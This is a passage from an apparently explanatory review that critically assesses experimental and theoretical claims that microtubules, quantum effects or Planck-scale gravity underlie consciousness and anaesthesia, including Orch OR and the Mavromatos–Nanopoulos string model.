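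After the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex, with a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 109 seconds (p = 0.0016). Seven of the eight rats took longer. The effect size, Cohen's d, was 1.9, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. But d compares the delay with the variation among the animals, so it reflects the effect's consistency as much as its size. When Khan and colleagues left out eight outlying measurements, the confidence interval fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, yet d rose to 5.4.

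The main weakness is that every rat had its drug-free sessions first, so the delay might reflect growing tolerance to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance would add about 40 seconds, too little to explain a delay of 69. Their estimate is very uncertain. It assumes that tolerance added 2.5 seconds a day for 16 days, but the confidence interval for the daily change runs from a decrease of 10.5 seconds to an increase of 14.5. At the upper end, tolerance would add 232 seconds. Without the outliers, the delay is short enough that even 40 seconds would explain most or all of it.

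Four other rats that never received epothilone also slowed down, by 69 seconds over about 70 days of repeated sessions. After a break, their times rose by 4.5 seconds a day, the same rate as in the treated rats after the injection. The experiment is at most suggestive, because it had no control group given dummy injections on the same schedule to show how much of the delay was due to the drug.

Li, You and colleagues (2025), in *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, used a better design, with separate groups of 11 or 12 male mice. They gave each group a drug or saline for two to five weeks, then raised the concentration of isoflurane in steps and worked out the level at which half the mice lost the righting reflex:

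| Drug | Effect on microtubules | Isoflurane needed with the drug | Isoflurane needed with saline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | Stabilises them | 0.75% | 0.97% |
| Paclitaxel | Stabilises them | 1.05% | 0.98% |
| Vinblastine | Breaks them down | 0.74% | 0.98% |
| Morphine | Alters tubulin indirectly | 1.16% | 0.97% |

In this experiment, the microtubule stabiliser epothilone D made mice easier to anaesthetise, which is almost the same effect as that of a drug that breaks microtubules down. Its close relative epothilone B, also a stabiliser, had supposedly made rats harder to anaesthetise. The experiment therefore does not very convincingly support two claims made about it. Wiest and Puniani (2025), in *Conscious active inference II*, write that it "dramatically confirmed" that microtubule drugs interact with isoflurane, and Ma and Wang say that it "broadly replicated" the rat study.

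The experiments differ in species, drug, dose and method, so the mouse result does not strictly contradict the rat result. The mouse result is consistent with some role for microtubules, but it has other possible explanations. Vinblastine barely enters the brain, so its effect may originate elsewhere in the body. Epothilone D changed the acidity and carbon dioxide level of the blood, and morphine acts on opioid receptors. The control mice received saline without the solvents used for some of the drugs, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

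### Tadpoles and cancer patients

In 2013 Emerson and colleagues found evidence that anthracene anaesthetics, experimental compounds that immobilise tadpoles, work partly by acting on microtubules. Two drugs that stabilise microtubules, epothilone D and discodermolide, made the tadpoles more resistant to the anaesthetics. This evidence is more direct than that from the rodent experiments, because it connects a particular anaesthetic to microtubules and shows that drugs acting on microtubules counteract it. But, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, the compounds were anthracenes and neurosteroids, not isoflurane. Also, a tadpole that has stopped swimming may be paralysed rather than unconscious.

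A study of breast-cancer surgery provides weaker evidence. Patients who had taken taxanes, microtubule stabilisers such as paclitaxel, had a larger rise in blood pressure when the surgeon cut and needed more opioid painkillers than other patients. Khan and colleagues cite this as a sign of resistance to anaesthesia, but they note that heart rates and the amount of anaesthetic given did not differ significantly between the two groups. Taxanes hardly reach the brain, and they often damage nerves elsewhere in the body, which could change how patients respond to an incision.

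Patients on these drugs remain conscious, which seems awkward for a theory that locates consciousness in microtubules. This objection is stronger than the one Grush and Churchland based on colchicine, because epothilones do reach the brain. China approved epothilone D for metastatic breast cancer in 2021, and the known side effects of epothilone B include tiredness and weakness, but not loss of consciousness. Still, a stabiliser leaves microtubules intact, and energy still moved between the tryptophans when Kalra and colleagues used a large excess of paclitaxel. Orch OR is therefore compatible with patients staying conscious, but only if binding a drug to microtubules does not alone disrupt the supposed quantum state. Its supporters then need to explain why a weakly bound anaesthetic does disrupt it.

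### Xenon isotopes

Xenon is an anaesthetic gas that forms almost no chemical bonds. Its isotopes have nearly the same mass and the same electrons, but some have nuclear spin and others have none. If spin changes how well xenon works, ordinary chemistry cannot easily explain the difference. Li, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice* (2018). They divided 80 male mice into four groups of 20 and gave each group a different isotope together with 0.50% isoflurane. The concentrations of xenon at which half the mice should lose the righting reflex were as follows:

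| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Concentration of xenon |
|---|---|---|
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 70% |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 72% |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 99% |
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 105% |

The two isotopes with spin were about 30% less potent. However, at normal pressure a gas cannot make up 105% of what a mouse breathes, and the mice also needed oxygen, so the last two values must come from extending a fitted curve beyond the concentrations the mice could receive. The isotopes may still differ, but the size of the difference is less certain than it appears in the table.

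Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, are interested in quantum theories of consciousness and propose further experiments of this kind, but they think the finding still needs confirmation. If other laboratories confirm it, it will be one of the most interesting results in the field, though it will not be specific evidence for a role for microtubules. Smith, Zadeh Haghighi and colleagues (2021), in *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia*, explain the difference with radical pairs, which are correlated electron spins of the kind that may give birds their magnetic compass. Their explanation does not require a large shared quantum state or wave-function collapse.

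### Evidence for receptors and other targets

The usual view is that anaesthetics act on several kinds of protein, especially those that control the electrical activity of neurons. The most familiar is the GABA-A receptor, a channel that makes a neuron less active when the chemical messenger GABA binds to the receptor. Many anaesthetics strengthen this effect. Geneticists have bred mice with a single amino acid changed in the receptor's β3 subunit. The change makes receptors with this subunit insensitive to many anaesthetics, and the mice resist etomidate and propofol even though their microtubules are normal.

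This matters particularly for etomidate, one of the two anaesthetics that reduced energy transfer in the microtubules Kalra and colleagues tested. If that reduction were the main cause of unconsciousness, a small change to a receptor in the cell membrane should make little difference to the drug's effect.

The evidence about isoflurane is less clear. Lor, Perouansky and Pearce (2020), in *Isoflurane Potentiation of GABAA Receptors Is Reduced but Not Eliminated*, found that isoflurane still strengthened currents through the altered receptors, though less than in normal receptors. The mutant mice are therefore a poor test of how much isoflurane's action depends on GABA-A receptors.

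Isoflurane clearly has other targets. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* (2025) concerns a channel that releases calcium from stores inside cells. Mice with a version of the channel that does not respond to isoflurane were harder to anaesthetise, and the experimenters did not know which mice had this version until after the tests. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, also affect the response to anaesthetics. In *Altered Anesthetic Sensitivity of Mice Lacking Ndufs4*, Quintana, Morgan and colleagues (2012) found that mice with a defect in the first stage of the mitochondrial energy chain responded abnormally to anaesthetics. Similar defects can make worms and children unusually sensitive to volatile anaesthetics.

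This evidence does not rule out microtubules as a further target. But changing one site in one protein is a much more specific test than giving an animal a cancer drug that affects transport, cell division and nerves throughout the body. The equivalent experiment for microtubules would be to alter the site where an anaesthetic binds to tubulin and see whether the animals resist the anaesthetic. That may be difficult if anaesthetics bind weakly at 16 sites, as Kalra and colleagues' simulations suggest.

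### Wiest's case for a quantum substrate

The neuroscientist Michael Wiest, who led the rat study, draws this evidence together in Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*. Three long-standing observations about inhaled anaesthetics suggest to him that they have one main target:

- Their potency rises with their solubility in olive oil, a relationship known as the Meyer–Overton correlation. This holds across a wide range of potencies.
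- The effective dose of each anaesthetic varies little between species, although the species have different sets of ion channels.
- Half a dose of one anaesthetic plus half a dose of another works about as well as a full dose of either, even when only one of them has a strong effect on a given receptor.

Wiest relies on a 2008 analysis by Eger and colleagues, who found that no known combination of ion channels explained these facts but did not rule out microtubules. In later computer models, Craddock and colleagues found that the potency of eight anaesthetics matched how strongly the drugs disturbed terahertz vibrations in tubulin. Wiest concludes that microtubules may be the main target, with GABA-A receptors and others making smaller contributions. He then argues that anaesthetics acting on microtubules disrupt a quantum state shared by many neurons.

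The case for a common target is serious, but it doesn't single out microtubules. Oil solubility indicates how easily a molecule enters any greasy pocket, and many proteins have such pockets. A model in which anaesthetics act on a greasy part of tubulin will therefore tend to reproduce the Meyer–Overton correlation even if tubulin isn't the real target. Doses of two drugs can also add up when they act on different proteins that quieten the same circuits.

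Another problem is that Eger and colleagues were trying to explain immobility, not unconsciousness. The standard measure of an inhaled anaesthetic's potency is the concentration at which half of patients or animals no longer move in response to a painful stimulus. That response depends largely on the spinal cord. Wiest points out that anaesthetics stop movement in plants and single-celled organisms, which have microtubules but no neurons. He sees this as support for an ancient common target, but it could equally mean that immobility is a poor guide to consciousness.

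A further difficulty is that microtubules occur in nearly every kind of cell. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* (2026) recounts an objection from the neuroscientists Bernard Baars and David Edelman, who note that microtubules are also found in plant cells and in brain regions that do not contribute to conscious experience. They think large-scale activity between the cortex and the thalamus separates conscious from unconscious states. Wiest can answer that only some microtubules are organised in the right way, but that organisation would then need its own explanation, and experiments on purified microtubules cannot reveal it.

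Wiest's evidence for quantum effects is mainly the resonances, the superradiance, the xenon result and a claim about brain scans. In 2022 Kerskens and López-Pérez reported an unusual magnetic resonance signal that followed the heartbeat, differed between sleep and waking, and correlated with short-term memory. They interpreted it as a sign of entanglement in the brain. The physicist Warren Warren disputed this, and Wiest objects that Warren offered no classical explanation of the signal. But the lack of a classical explanation is not evidence of entanglement. Blood flow and tissue movement also follow the heartbeat, and nothing in the scans connects the signal with microtubules.

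Wiest also suggests that a quantum memory could store exponentially more patterns than a classical network, and that quantum probability describes some human judgements better than classical probability does. He calls these points circumstantial. The judgements show only that the mathematics fits people's behaviour, which an ordinary neural network might also produce.

Khan and colleagues, with Wiest as senior author, concede that their result may be compatible with classical theories, since anaesthetics might weaken the signals between neurons by disturbing transport along microtubules. They consider this less likely because other proteins seem to explain how isoflurane weakens those signals. But this does not favour the quantum account either, because it also reduces the need to suppose that isoflurane acts on microtubules at all.

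### Four claims in order of support

The experiments bear on four claims, listed here from the best supported to the least:

1. **Microtubules show quantum optical effects.** Energy does move between tryptophans in purified microtubules. Superradiance is a plausible explanation of the higher quantum yield, and measurements of how quickly the fluorescence fades could strengthen the case. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, which is sympathetic to quantum theories, lists another test that still has to be done: whether anaesthetics reduce the cooperative fluorescence reversibly and in proportion to the dose. A good version would include convulsants and similar molecules that do not anaesthetise.

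2. **Microtubules matter to anaesthesia.** The tadpole experiments support this for anthracenes. For isoflurane, the rat study is too weak and the mouse results too mixed to show more than a possible contribution. If the claim is true, disrupted transport inside neurons could be the reason.

3. **The quantum effects serve cognition.** No experiment has shown that an animal perceives, remembers or decides anything by means of them. Bandyopadhyay's recordings come closest, because they connect microtubule oscillations with firing, but they await independent replication and the oscillations may be classical.

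4. **Gravity collapses quantum states in microtubules.** None of these experiments tests this claim, and the optical effects are far too small for it. A network of 100,000 tryptophans corresponds to about 12,500 tubulins, whereas by Hameroff and Penrose's own method a collapse within 10⁻⁸ seconds requires about 5 × 10¹⁶. The tryptophans also share a single excitation, which shifts some electrons and hardly moves any nuclei, so the two alternatives have almost the same distribution of mass.

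## String-theory and other proposals linking the brain to quantum gravity

Penrose's criterion estimates how long a superposition lasts but gives no equation for its collapse. In 1995 the physicists Nick Mavromatos and Dimitri Nanopoulos proposed one for microtubules. They took it from string theory, which describes the basic constituents of nature as tiny vibrating strings. Many physicists hope string theory will unite gravity with quantum mechanics. In Mavromatos and Nanopoulos's original model, Planck-scale disturbances of spacetime end a quantum state in the brain after about a second, but gravity plays no role in their current model.

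### A microtubule as a string

Mavromatos and Nanopoulos (1995), in *A Non-Critical String (Liouville) Approach to Brain Microtubules*, start from a classical model of one column of tubulins. When a tubulin's mobile electron moves from one half of the protein to the other, the electric dipole tilts by 29 degrees, which amounts to a small displacement u along the tube. The displacement at position x and time t obeys

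M ∂²u/∂t² − K ∂²u/∂x² − Au + Bu³ + γ ∂u/∂t − qE = 0

Here M is the mass of a tubulin and K is the stiffness of the column. The terms with A and B give each tubulin two preferred positions, γ is the friction from the surrounding water, and qE is the force of the tube's electric field on the mobile charge. One solution is a kink between the two positions. It travels at about 2 metres per second and keeps its energy because the electric field replaces the energy lost to friction.

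The link to string theory is a mathematical resemblance. A moving string sweeps out a two-dimensional surface, and the theory is consistent only if the physics on that surface looks the same at every scale. This condition restricts the fields in the spacetime the string moves through. In a spacetime with one dimension of space and one of time, one of the restrictions has the same form as the equation for the kink. The displacement u corresponds to one of the string's fields, and the friction comes from another. The speed of sound in the microtubule, about a kilometre per second, replaces the speed of light.

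Mavromatos and Nanopoulos then add gravity. They argue that when tubulins switch abruptly, the disturbance can briefly create a microscopic black hole in the two-dimensional spacetime. The displacements become linked to infinitely many other states of the string, which extend throughout the spacetime and which no local measurement can detect. Without access to these hidden states, an observer finds that the displacements follow a modified quantum law. In units where ħ is 1, it is

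dρ/dt = i[ρ, H] + i Σ β_i G_ij [g_j, ρ]

As in Diósi's equation, ρ is the density matrix and the first term is ordinary quantum evolution. The g_j are the string's fields, here the displacements of the tubulins. Each β_i measures how far a field is from meeting the consistency condition, and G_ij sets the weight of each pair of fields. If the condition holds exactly, every β_i is zero and the equation reduces to ordinary quantum mechanics. Otherwise the second term gradually removes the interference between different patterns of displacement. For N tubulins and two patterns that differ by Δu, the interference falls with time t as e^(−DNt(Δu)²), where D is a constant.

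These black holes may have nothing to do with gravity. The two-dimensional spacetime is a way of describing a protein tube, and a "black hole" in it could be a feature of the description. Mavromatos and Nanopoulos concede in a footnote that the black holes might represent entanglement with other structures in the brain, in which case the relevant length would not be the Planck length. Nanopoulos (1995), in *Theory of Brain Function, Quantum Mechanics and Superstrings*, also allows an "agnostic" version, which keeps the equation, fits its parameters to the tissue and ignores gravity. He admits that the underlying interpretation of string theory is "not universally, to put it mildly, accepted".

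### A collapse time of one second

To predict a collapse time, Mavromatos and Nanopoulos assume that real gravity is involved. Their estimate is

t ≈ ħM/(N E²)

where M is 10¹⁸ gigaelectronvolts, about a tenth of the Planck energy, and E is the energy of a kink, about one electronvolt. A single tubulin would take some 20,000 years to collapse, and 10¹² tubulins acting together would take about 0.7 seconds. At 10⁸ tubulins per neuron, the figure they use, that is 10,000 neurons, or a ten-millionth of the brain. They consider this close to the fraction involved in perception. The match is no more impressive than the similar one in Orch OR, since E is only a rough figure and enters as a square. A kink with a tenth of the energy would take a hundred times longer.

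They make a second estimate from a theory in which wormholes, tiny tunnels in spacetime, destroy coherence. For a mass m displaced by a distance d, the theory gives a decoherence time proportional to M³/(N m⁶ d²). They take m to be the effective mass of a kink, about three proton masses, and d to be 4 nanometres. The result for 10¹² tubulins is again a few seconds, and they write that the agreement "cannot be a coincidence".

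The two formulas agree only for particular values of their inputs, so their agreement could very easily be a coincidence. The second formula depends on the sixth power of m, so using one proton mass instead of three raises the answer from about 3 seconds to about 40 minutes. The effective mass describes how a wave moves along the tube, and there is no obvious reason why gravity should act on it as it does on a lump of matter. The formulas also depend differently on the strength of gravity. If M were ten times larger, the first time would be ten times longer and the second a thousand times longer.

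Penrose's criterion depends instead on how far the mass of each nucleus moves. If the nuclei are treated as bare, as Hameroff and Penrose treat them, it gives a collapse time of about a millisecond for 10¹² tubulins, several hundred times shorter than the time in the string model. The string model also has a different mechanism, in which coherence is lost to hidden states, much as it is lost to air molecules in ordinary decoherence. Mavromatos and Nanopoulos add a random process that drives the system towards one outcome, but say that predicting which outcome to expect would require a more complete string theory. The process has no non-computable element, which Penrose's argument about understanding requires. The model's advantage over Diósi's equation is that, by their derivation, it conserves energy on average, so matter should not steadily heat up.

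Nanopoulos suggests that the collapse makes many synapses release their chemical messengers at the same moment, turning an intention into an action. He also uses the model to explain why each half of the brain controls the opposite side of the body. In his account, signals that travel farther involve more tubulins, so the collapse comes sooner. The model is hard to test because it can explain so much so easily.

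The model's account of memory has a more definite fault. Its equations have infinitely many conserved quantities, which Mavromatos and Nanopoulos propose as labels for stored memories. There are infinitely many only because the model treats the column of tubulins as continuous. A real column of n tubulins with two positions each has only 2ⁿ arrangements, which is a huge number but no more than an ordinary n-bit classical memory has.

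Ordinary decoherence is the worst problem. The model requires 10¹² tubulins to stay isolated for about a second, but Tegmark estimated that a kink of this kind would decohere in 10⁻¹³ seconds. Hagan and colleagues could answer that Orch OR does not involve kinks, but this model does.

### From gravity to quantum cavities

Mavromatos and Nanopoulos soon turned to a different source of decoherence. In *Quantum Mechanics in Cell Microtubules*, based on a 1997 talk, they treat the microtubule as a cavity, like the mirrored boxes in which physicists trap light to study single atoms. Ordered water inside the tube takes the place of the light, and the tubulins take the place of the atoms. Coherence ends when energy leaks out through the walls, which they estimate takes between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ seconds.

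With Andreas Mershin, they developed this model further in 2025. Mavromatos and colleagues state that its decoherence comes from ordinary, non-gravitational surroundings and that electrical forces between dipoles dominate all other effects, including quantum gravity. The 1995 formula supports this. A microtubule one micrometre long has roughly a thousand tubulins, so gravity would take about 20 years to collapse its state, while the cavity would lose coherence within a microsecond. For gravity to collapse the state of even the original model's 10¹² tubulins, they would have to stay coherent almost a million times longer than the cavity allows.

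In the newer model, a stimulus entangles the tubulins, which then settle into the wave that carries energy along the tube most efficiently. The basic unit of information is a group of four neighbouring tubulins with 16 possible combinations of states. Mavromatos and colleagues argue that a microsecond of coherence is long enough, because a wave moving at up to 155 metres per second crosses a micrometre in less than 10⁻⁸ seconds. But the paper also gives speeds of 2 to 20 metres per second. At those speeds a wave would need 1 to 12 microseconds to cross an average microtubule, which is 25 micrometres long, and the coherence would be gone by then.

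The connection to nerve impulses is also weak. Their figures for tubulin's dipole and the electric field of an impulse imply that the impulse would change a tubulin's energy by about 0.007 electronvolts. They print a tenth of that, apparently because of an arithmetic error. Either value is below the thermal energy of 0.027 electronvolts, and they accept that something would have to strengthen the field locally.

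This model is at least easier to test than the one with black holes. If the water and the tubulins exchange energy quickly enough, a peak in the microtubule's absorption spectrum should split in two. When both have the same frequency ω₀, the new peaks are at ω₀ ± λ√N, where N is the number of tubulins and λ is the coupling strength of one tubulin. Coupled classical oscillators also produce this splitting, so the two peaks would confirm the cavity but not the entanglement.

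In a second proposed test, experimenters would create pairs of entangled photons and convert one photon of each pair into an electrical wave on a gold film coated with tubulin. They would then convert the wave back into a photon and check whether it was still entangled with its partner. Entanglement survived passage through bare gold in earlier experiments, so its survival with tubulin present would show little without evidence that the protein itself had held the quantum state.

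A direct measurement of decoherence would be more informative. According to *Quantum Mechanical Aspects of Cell Microtubules* (2010), a coherence lifetime as short as 4 × 10⁻¹³ seconds would seriously undermine the cavity model. Giorgos Kanellos at the University of Athens is now trying to test predictions of the theory, according to *Σεμινάριο με τον Δημήτρη Νανόπουλο*, the notice for an online seminar with Nanopoulos in October 2026. The notice gives no results and describes the idea as an open hypothesis. *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* (2026), a review of the wider field, also treats microtubules as an unresolved candidate for quantum effects on light and energy transfer, and considers quantum computation in the brain still speculative.

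### Experience and values in the geometry of spacetime

Hameroff and Penrose still give gravity a central role. They hold that every collapse, whether in a brain or a rock, has an element of experience, which they call "proto-conscious". They compare the collapses to the "occasions of experience" of the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who held that reality consists of events with some experiential side. On this view, the raw ingredients of experience are as basic as mass or electric charge and belong to the geometry of spacetime at the Planck scale.

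Penrose also believes, like Plato, that mathematical truths exist independently of anyone who thinks about them. He and Hameroff suggest that such truths, and perhaps ethical and aesthetic values, are embedded in Planck-scale geometry and influence which alternative survives a collapse. This influence would be the source of the non-computable choice in Orch OR.

The suggestion addresses a real difficulty for Platonists, who must explain how a physical brain could learn about objects that have no location and no effects. If mathematical truths left a physical imprint, a brain might respond to it. But it is hard to say what the imprint would consist of. There is no largest prime number whatever the shape of spacetime, so the geometry would not make this true, and a person whose brain responded to the geometry would still need some reason to trust it. The theory also doesn't explain how a brain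 could detect an imprint that small, since its formula for collapse does not depend on any pattern at the Planck length.

No physical measurement could detect the proto-conscious elements directly, because a collapse with experience would last as long and leave the same traces as one without it. If experimenters ruled out gravitational collapse, Hameroff and Penrose would lose the events they link to experience, but confirming that such collapse occurs would not show that it involves any experience.

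The claim about values would be testable if the values changed how often each outcome occurs. Quantum mechanics predicts these frequencies precisely, so a bias would be detectable after enough repetitions. But nobody has specified which outcomes the values would favour, or by how much, and the values might not change the frequencies at all.

### Quantum theories of the brain without gravity

Several other proposals rely only on standard quantum mechanics, and evidence for them would not support either Orch OR or the string model. In 2015 the physicist Matthew Fisher suggested that the nuclear spins of phosphorus atoms, protected inside small clusters of calcium phosphate, could stay entangled long enough to affect when neurons release their chemical messengers. Hartmut Neven and his colleagues conjecture that experience arises when a superposition forms, whereas Penrose associates it with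 the collapse. According to Scientific American's *Experiments Prepare to Test Whether Consciousness Arises from Quantum Weirdness*, the first step in testing their idea is to find out whether fruit flies and brain organoids, small pieces of lab-grown brain tissue, respond differently to different isotopes of xenon. The next step is to try to entangle organoids with the qubits of a quantum computer. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, who is part of this effort, told the Allen Institute that doing the same with a human brain is "total science fiction right now". The physicist Onur Pusuluk accepts that quantum states in the brain decohere as fast as Tegmark calculated, but he thinks they leave behind classical correlations that affect how soon a neuron can fire again, according to Sutter's *New Quantum Brain Theory Suggests Neurons May Hide Invisible Information*. The 2026 review of quantum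 biology mentions a test-tube experiment in which magnetic isotopes changed how tubulin assembles into microtubules. If that result holds up, it would favour theories based on spin over those based on gravitational collapse.

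## Whether Planck-scale detail can make a difference to a neuron

Orch OR and the 1995 string model both need physics at the Planck scale to change what a neuron does. In most of science, detail that small makes no difference. Engineers can calculate how water flows through a pipe without knowing about atoms, and chemists can ignore the quarks inside a nucleus. Physicists can estimate the error in such approximations, and they estimate that the Planck scale has almost no effect on chemistry. That estimate could still be misleading if quantum theory itself is wrong, or if chaos magnifies tiny differences until they matter.

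### Why small scales usually drop out

An effective field theory is a quantum theory that includes only the particles and forces that matter below some chosen energy. In quantum physics high energies correspond to short distances. As Donoghue (2022) explains in *Quantum General Relativity and Effective Field Theory*, a particle too heavy for a process to create can therefore influence the process only over a very short distance. Part of that influence changes the values of constants such as the electron's charge, which physicists measure anyway. The rest consists of small corrections of the form

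c × (E/Λ)ⁿ

where E is the energy of the process, Λ is the energy at which the unknown physics begins, and n is 1, 2 or more. Theorists expect the number c to be roughly one.

Enrico Fermi's theory of radioactive beta decay is a familiar example. In the 1930s, he described the decay as a direct contact between four particles, decades before anyone discovered the W boson that carries the force between them. According to *Les Houches Lectures on Effective Field Theories and Gravitational Radiation*, the corrections to Fermi's theory are powers of E²/m², where E is the energy of the process and m is the mass of the W or Z boson. A typical decay releases about a million electronvolts (eV) and the W boson's mass is equivalent to 8 × 10¹⁰ eV, so leaving out the boson caused an error of about two parts in ten billion.

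The gap between chemistry and the Planck scale is far larger. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 eV, and the Planck energy is 1.2 × 10²⁸ eV. The ratio is 3 × 10⁻²⁸, and its square, the relevant power for gravity, is about 10⁻⁵⁵. Even at 10¹² eV, an energy that only particle accelerators and cosmic rays reach, *Effective field theory and fundamental interactions* gives a squared ratio of 10⁻³².

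Donoghue gives one quantum effect of gravity exactly. For two slow particles of masses M and m at a distance r, the gravitational energy is

V(r) = −(GMm/r) × [1 + 3G(M + m)/(rc²) + (41/10π) × Għ/(r²c³)]

The second term in the brackets comes from general relativity and the third from quantum mechanics. The third term is about the square of the ratio of the Planck length to r, so at 10⁻¹⁰ m, the size of an atom, it changes the force of gravity by a few parts in 10⁵⁰. Gravity between two protons is itself about 10³⁶ times weaker than their electrical repulsion. The quantum correction doesn't depend on the details of the final theory of quantum gravity, as long as that theory reduces to general relativity and ordinary quantum field theory at low energies.

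The Planck scale might still matter to life through the constants of low-energy physics, which *Asymptotically safe quantum gravity and its phenomenology* (2026) describes as carrying a "memory" of the deeper theory. With a different deeper theory, the electron might have a different mass, and chemistry might be impossible. But this influence is the same for every electron, whether in a brain or a stone, so it cannot explain the difference between one thought and another. Anyone who uses the electron's measured mass has already taken it into account.

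### Carroll's argument that we know the relevant laws

The physicist Sean Carroll applies this reasoning to everyday matter, including brains. Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, starts from what Frank Wilczek named the Core Theory, which combines the standard model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. The argument has six steps:

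1. The laws underlying everyday life take the form of an effective field theory.
2. The Core Theory is such a theory, and it agrees with every experiment at everyday energies.
3. It could be incomplete in only two ways: the known particles might behave differently than it predicts, or there might be unknown ones.
4. Any unexpected behaviour of the known particles should be negligible, because of the powers of E/Λ and the results of experiments.
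5. Any unknown particles must be too heavy, too rare or too weakly interacting to matter.
6. We therefore have good reason to think that we know these laws completely.

Experiments have tested the Core Theory up to about 10¹¹ eV per particle, about a hundred times the 10⁹ eV that Carroll sets as the limit of everyday life. That limit is high enough to include the nuclear reactions in the Sun, while chemistry involves a few eV. Only the energy per particle matters, so a large object such as a brain is well within the tested range.

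The fifth step relies on a general property of quantum field theory. If an unknown particle could disturb an electron in a neuron, a collision between an electron and its antiparticle could create that particle. Experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, would have noticed this as an additional way for the Z boson to decay. They measured the number of kinds of neutrino as 2.984 ± 0.008, and three are known. That excludes unknown particles lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ eV that interact with matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so weakly that, of the about 10²¹ that pass through a person in a lifetime, roughly one hits an atom. Particles heavier than 10¹¹ eV could have escaped detection, but there can be only about three per litre, or they would outweigh the dark matter in the Solar System.

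An unknown force is also unlikely to make a difference to a neuron. Experiments have not ruled out a new force a billion times stronger than gravity over distances of a micrometre, but such a force would still be 10²⁷ times weaker than electromagnetism.

Carroll does not claim to have proved the conclusion. The first step of his argument assumes that the world is entirely physical, that quantum mechanics and special relativity are correct, that widely separated events do not affect each other, and that matter at low energies behaves like particles. Steven Weinberg argued that the assumptions about physics lead to a quantum field theory, but he called this a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it rigorously.

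Page (2020) objects in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* that we have virtually no direct evidence about whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. This is true, since nobody has tested its equations inside a working brain. Wilczek (2015) points out in *Physics in 100 Years* that physicists have tested the equations far more accurately, and under far more extreme conditions, than chemistry or biology requires. Page could reply that none of those conditions included consciousness.

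Carroll's better answer is that an effective field theory lets us work out where it should fail. Nothing in Newton's law of gravity indicated whether it would break down for strong fields, weak fields or fast objects. The Core Theory should break down at high energies, which do not occur in brains. For it to fail in a brain, one of its assumptions must be wrong. Carroll gives the example of a force that appears when particles form a brain but not when the same particles form a cantaloupe. Such a force would violate locality, the principle that an object's field is the sum of the fields of its parts. It is conceivable, but there is no evidence for it.

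Gravity at short range is less certain than the rest of the Core Theory. According to *EPFL Lectures on General Relativity as a Quantum Field Theory* (2017), direct tests reach down only to several tens of micrometres. That is larger than the cell body of a typical neuron. If space has additional dimensions, gravity could be much stronger at shorter distances. This would hardly affect chemistry, where electrical forces dominate, but it would increase the gravitational self-energy E_G and so reduce the number of tubulins that Orch OR needs. *Implications for cognitive quantum computation and decoherence limits* considers this combination. Reducing the tubulin count this way would require a second undiscovered piece of physics in addition to the one Orch OR already assumes.

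### Changing quantum theory itself

*Low Energy Theorems of Quantum Gravity from Effective Field Theory* (Donoghue and Holstein, 2015) explicitly assumes conventional quantum field theory. Penrose rejects that assumption rather than proposing a small additional force.

The powers of E/Λ therefore don't rule out gravitational collapse, because they only limit how much an unknown effect can alter a process that already happens in ordinary quantum theory. The Schrödinger equation never removes one of the alternatives in an isolated superposition, so gravitational collapse would not be a small correction to a larger effect. The rate of collapse also increases with the total mass displaced, whereas the argument from effective field theory is about the energy of each particle.

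Carroll lists wave-function collapse as a possible loophole and names Penrose. He reasonably asks anyone who uses it to specify exactly how the equations change and what happens to energy conservation. Diósi has done this with an equation that experimenters can test, but Penrose has not.

A common objection to Orch OR is that E_G is too small to matter in warm tissue. Even for the fastest collapse in the theory, it is about 400,000 times smaller than the typical thermal energy of a molecule, kT:

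| Energy | Joules |
|---|---|
| E_G for a collapse in 500 milliseconds | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| E_G for a collapse in 25 milliseconds | 4 × 10⁻³³ |
| E_G for a collapse in 10⁻⁸ seconds | 10⁻²⁶ |
| Thermal energy at body temperature | 4 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Bond between two carbon atoms | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Planck energy | 2 × 10⁹ |

Hameroff and Penrose again reply that E_G is an uncertainty that only sets the time of the collapse. They add that E_G ought to be much smaller than chemical energies, because otherwise it might upset the energy balance of ordinary reactions.

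They are right about this, as the carbon-14 in the human body illustrates. A carbon-14 nucleus survives for about 8,000 years on average, so the uncertainty in its energy is ħ/τ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶ J. This is 10²⁵ times smaller than the thermal energy, yet the nuclei still decay at their usual rate. Heat is a problem for Orch OR because it causes decoherence, and the small size of E_G is not a separate objection.

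However, the reply doesn't explain how a collapse could affect the cell. When carbon-14 decays, it emits an electron with up to 156,000 eV, enough to break many chemical bonds. A gravitational collapse provides no such energy and can only leave a tubulin in one state instead of another. Heat will soon undo that result unless an energy barrier separates the two states. If heat gives the protein about 10¹² chances per second to switch, the barrier must be about 24 times kT, or 0.6 eV, for the state to last 25 milliseconds. So thermal energy does matter, and Orch OR requires a pair of states that are this stable but can still enter a superposition.

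If collapse came after decoherence and was random with the usual quantum probabilities, it would make no observable difference to the neuron. Hameroff and Penrose accept that such a collapse would be indistinguishable from an ordinary quantum measurement. To make a new kind of difference, gravity would have to end a superposition while its interference could still affect the neuron, or produce outcomes that were not simply random.

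### Chaos and the Planck length

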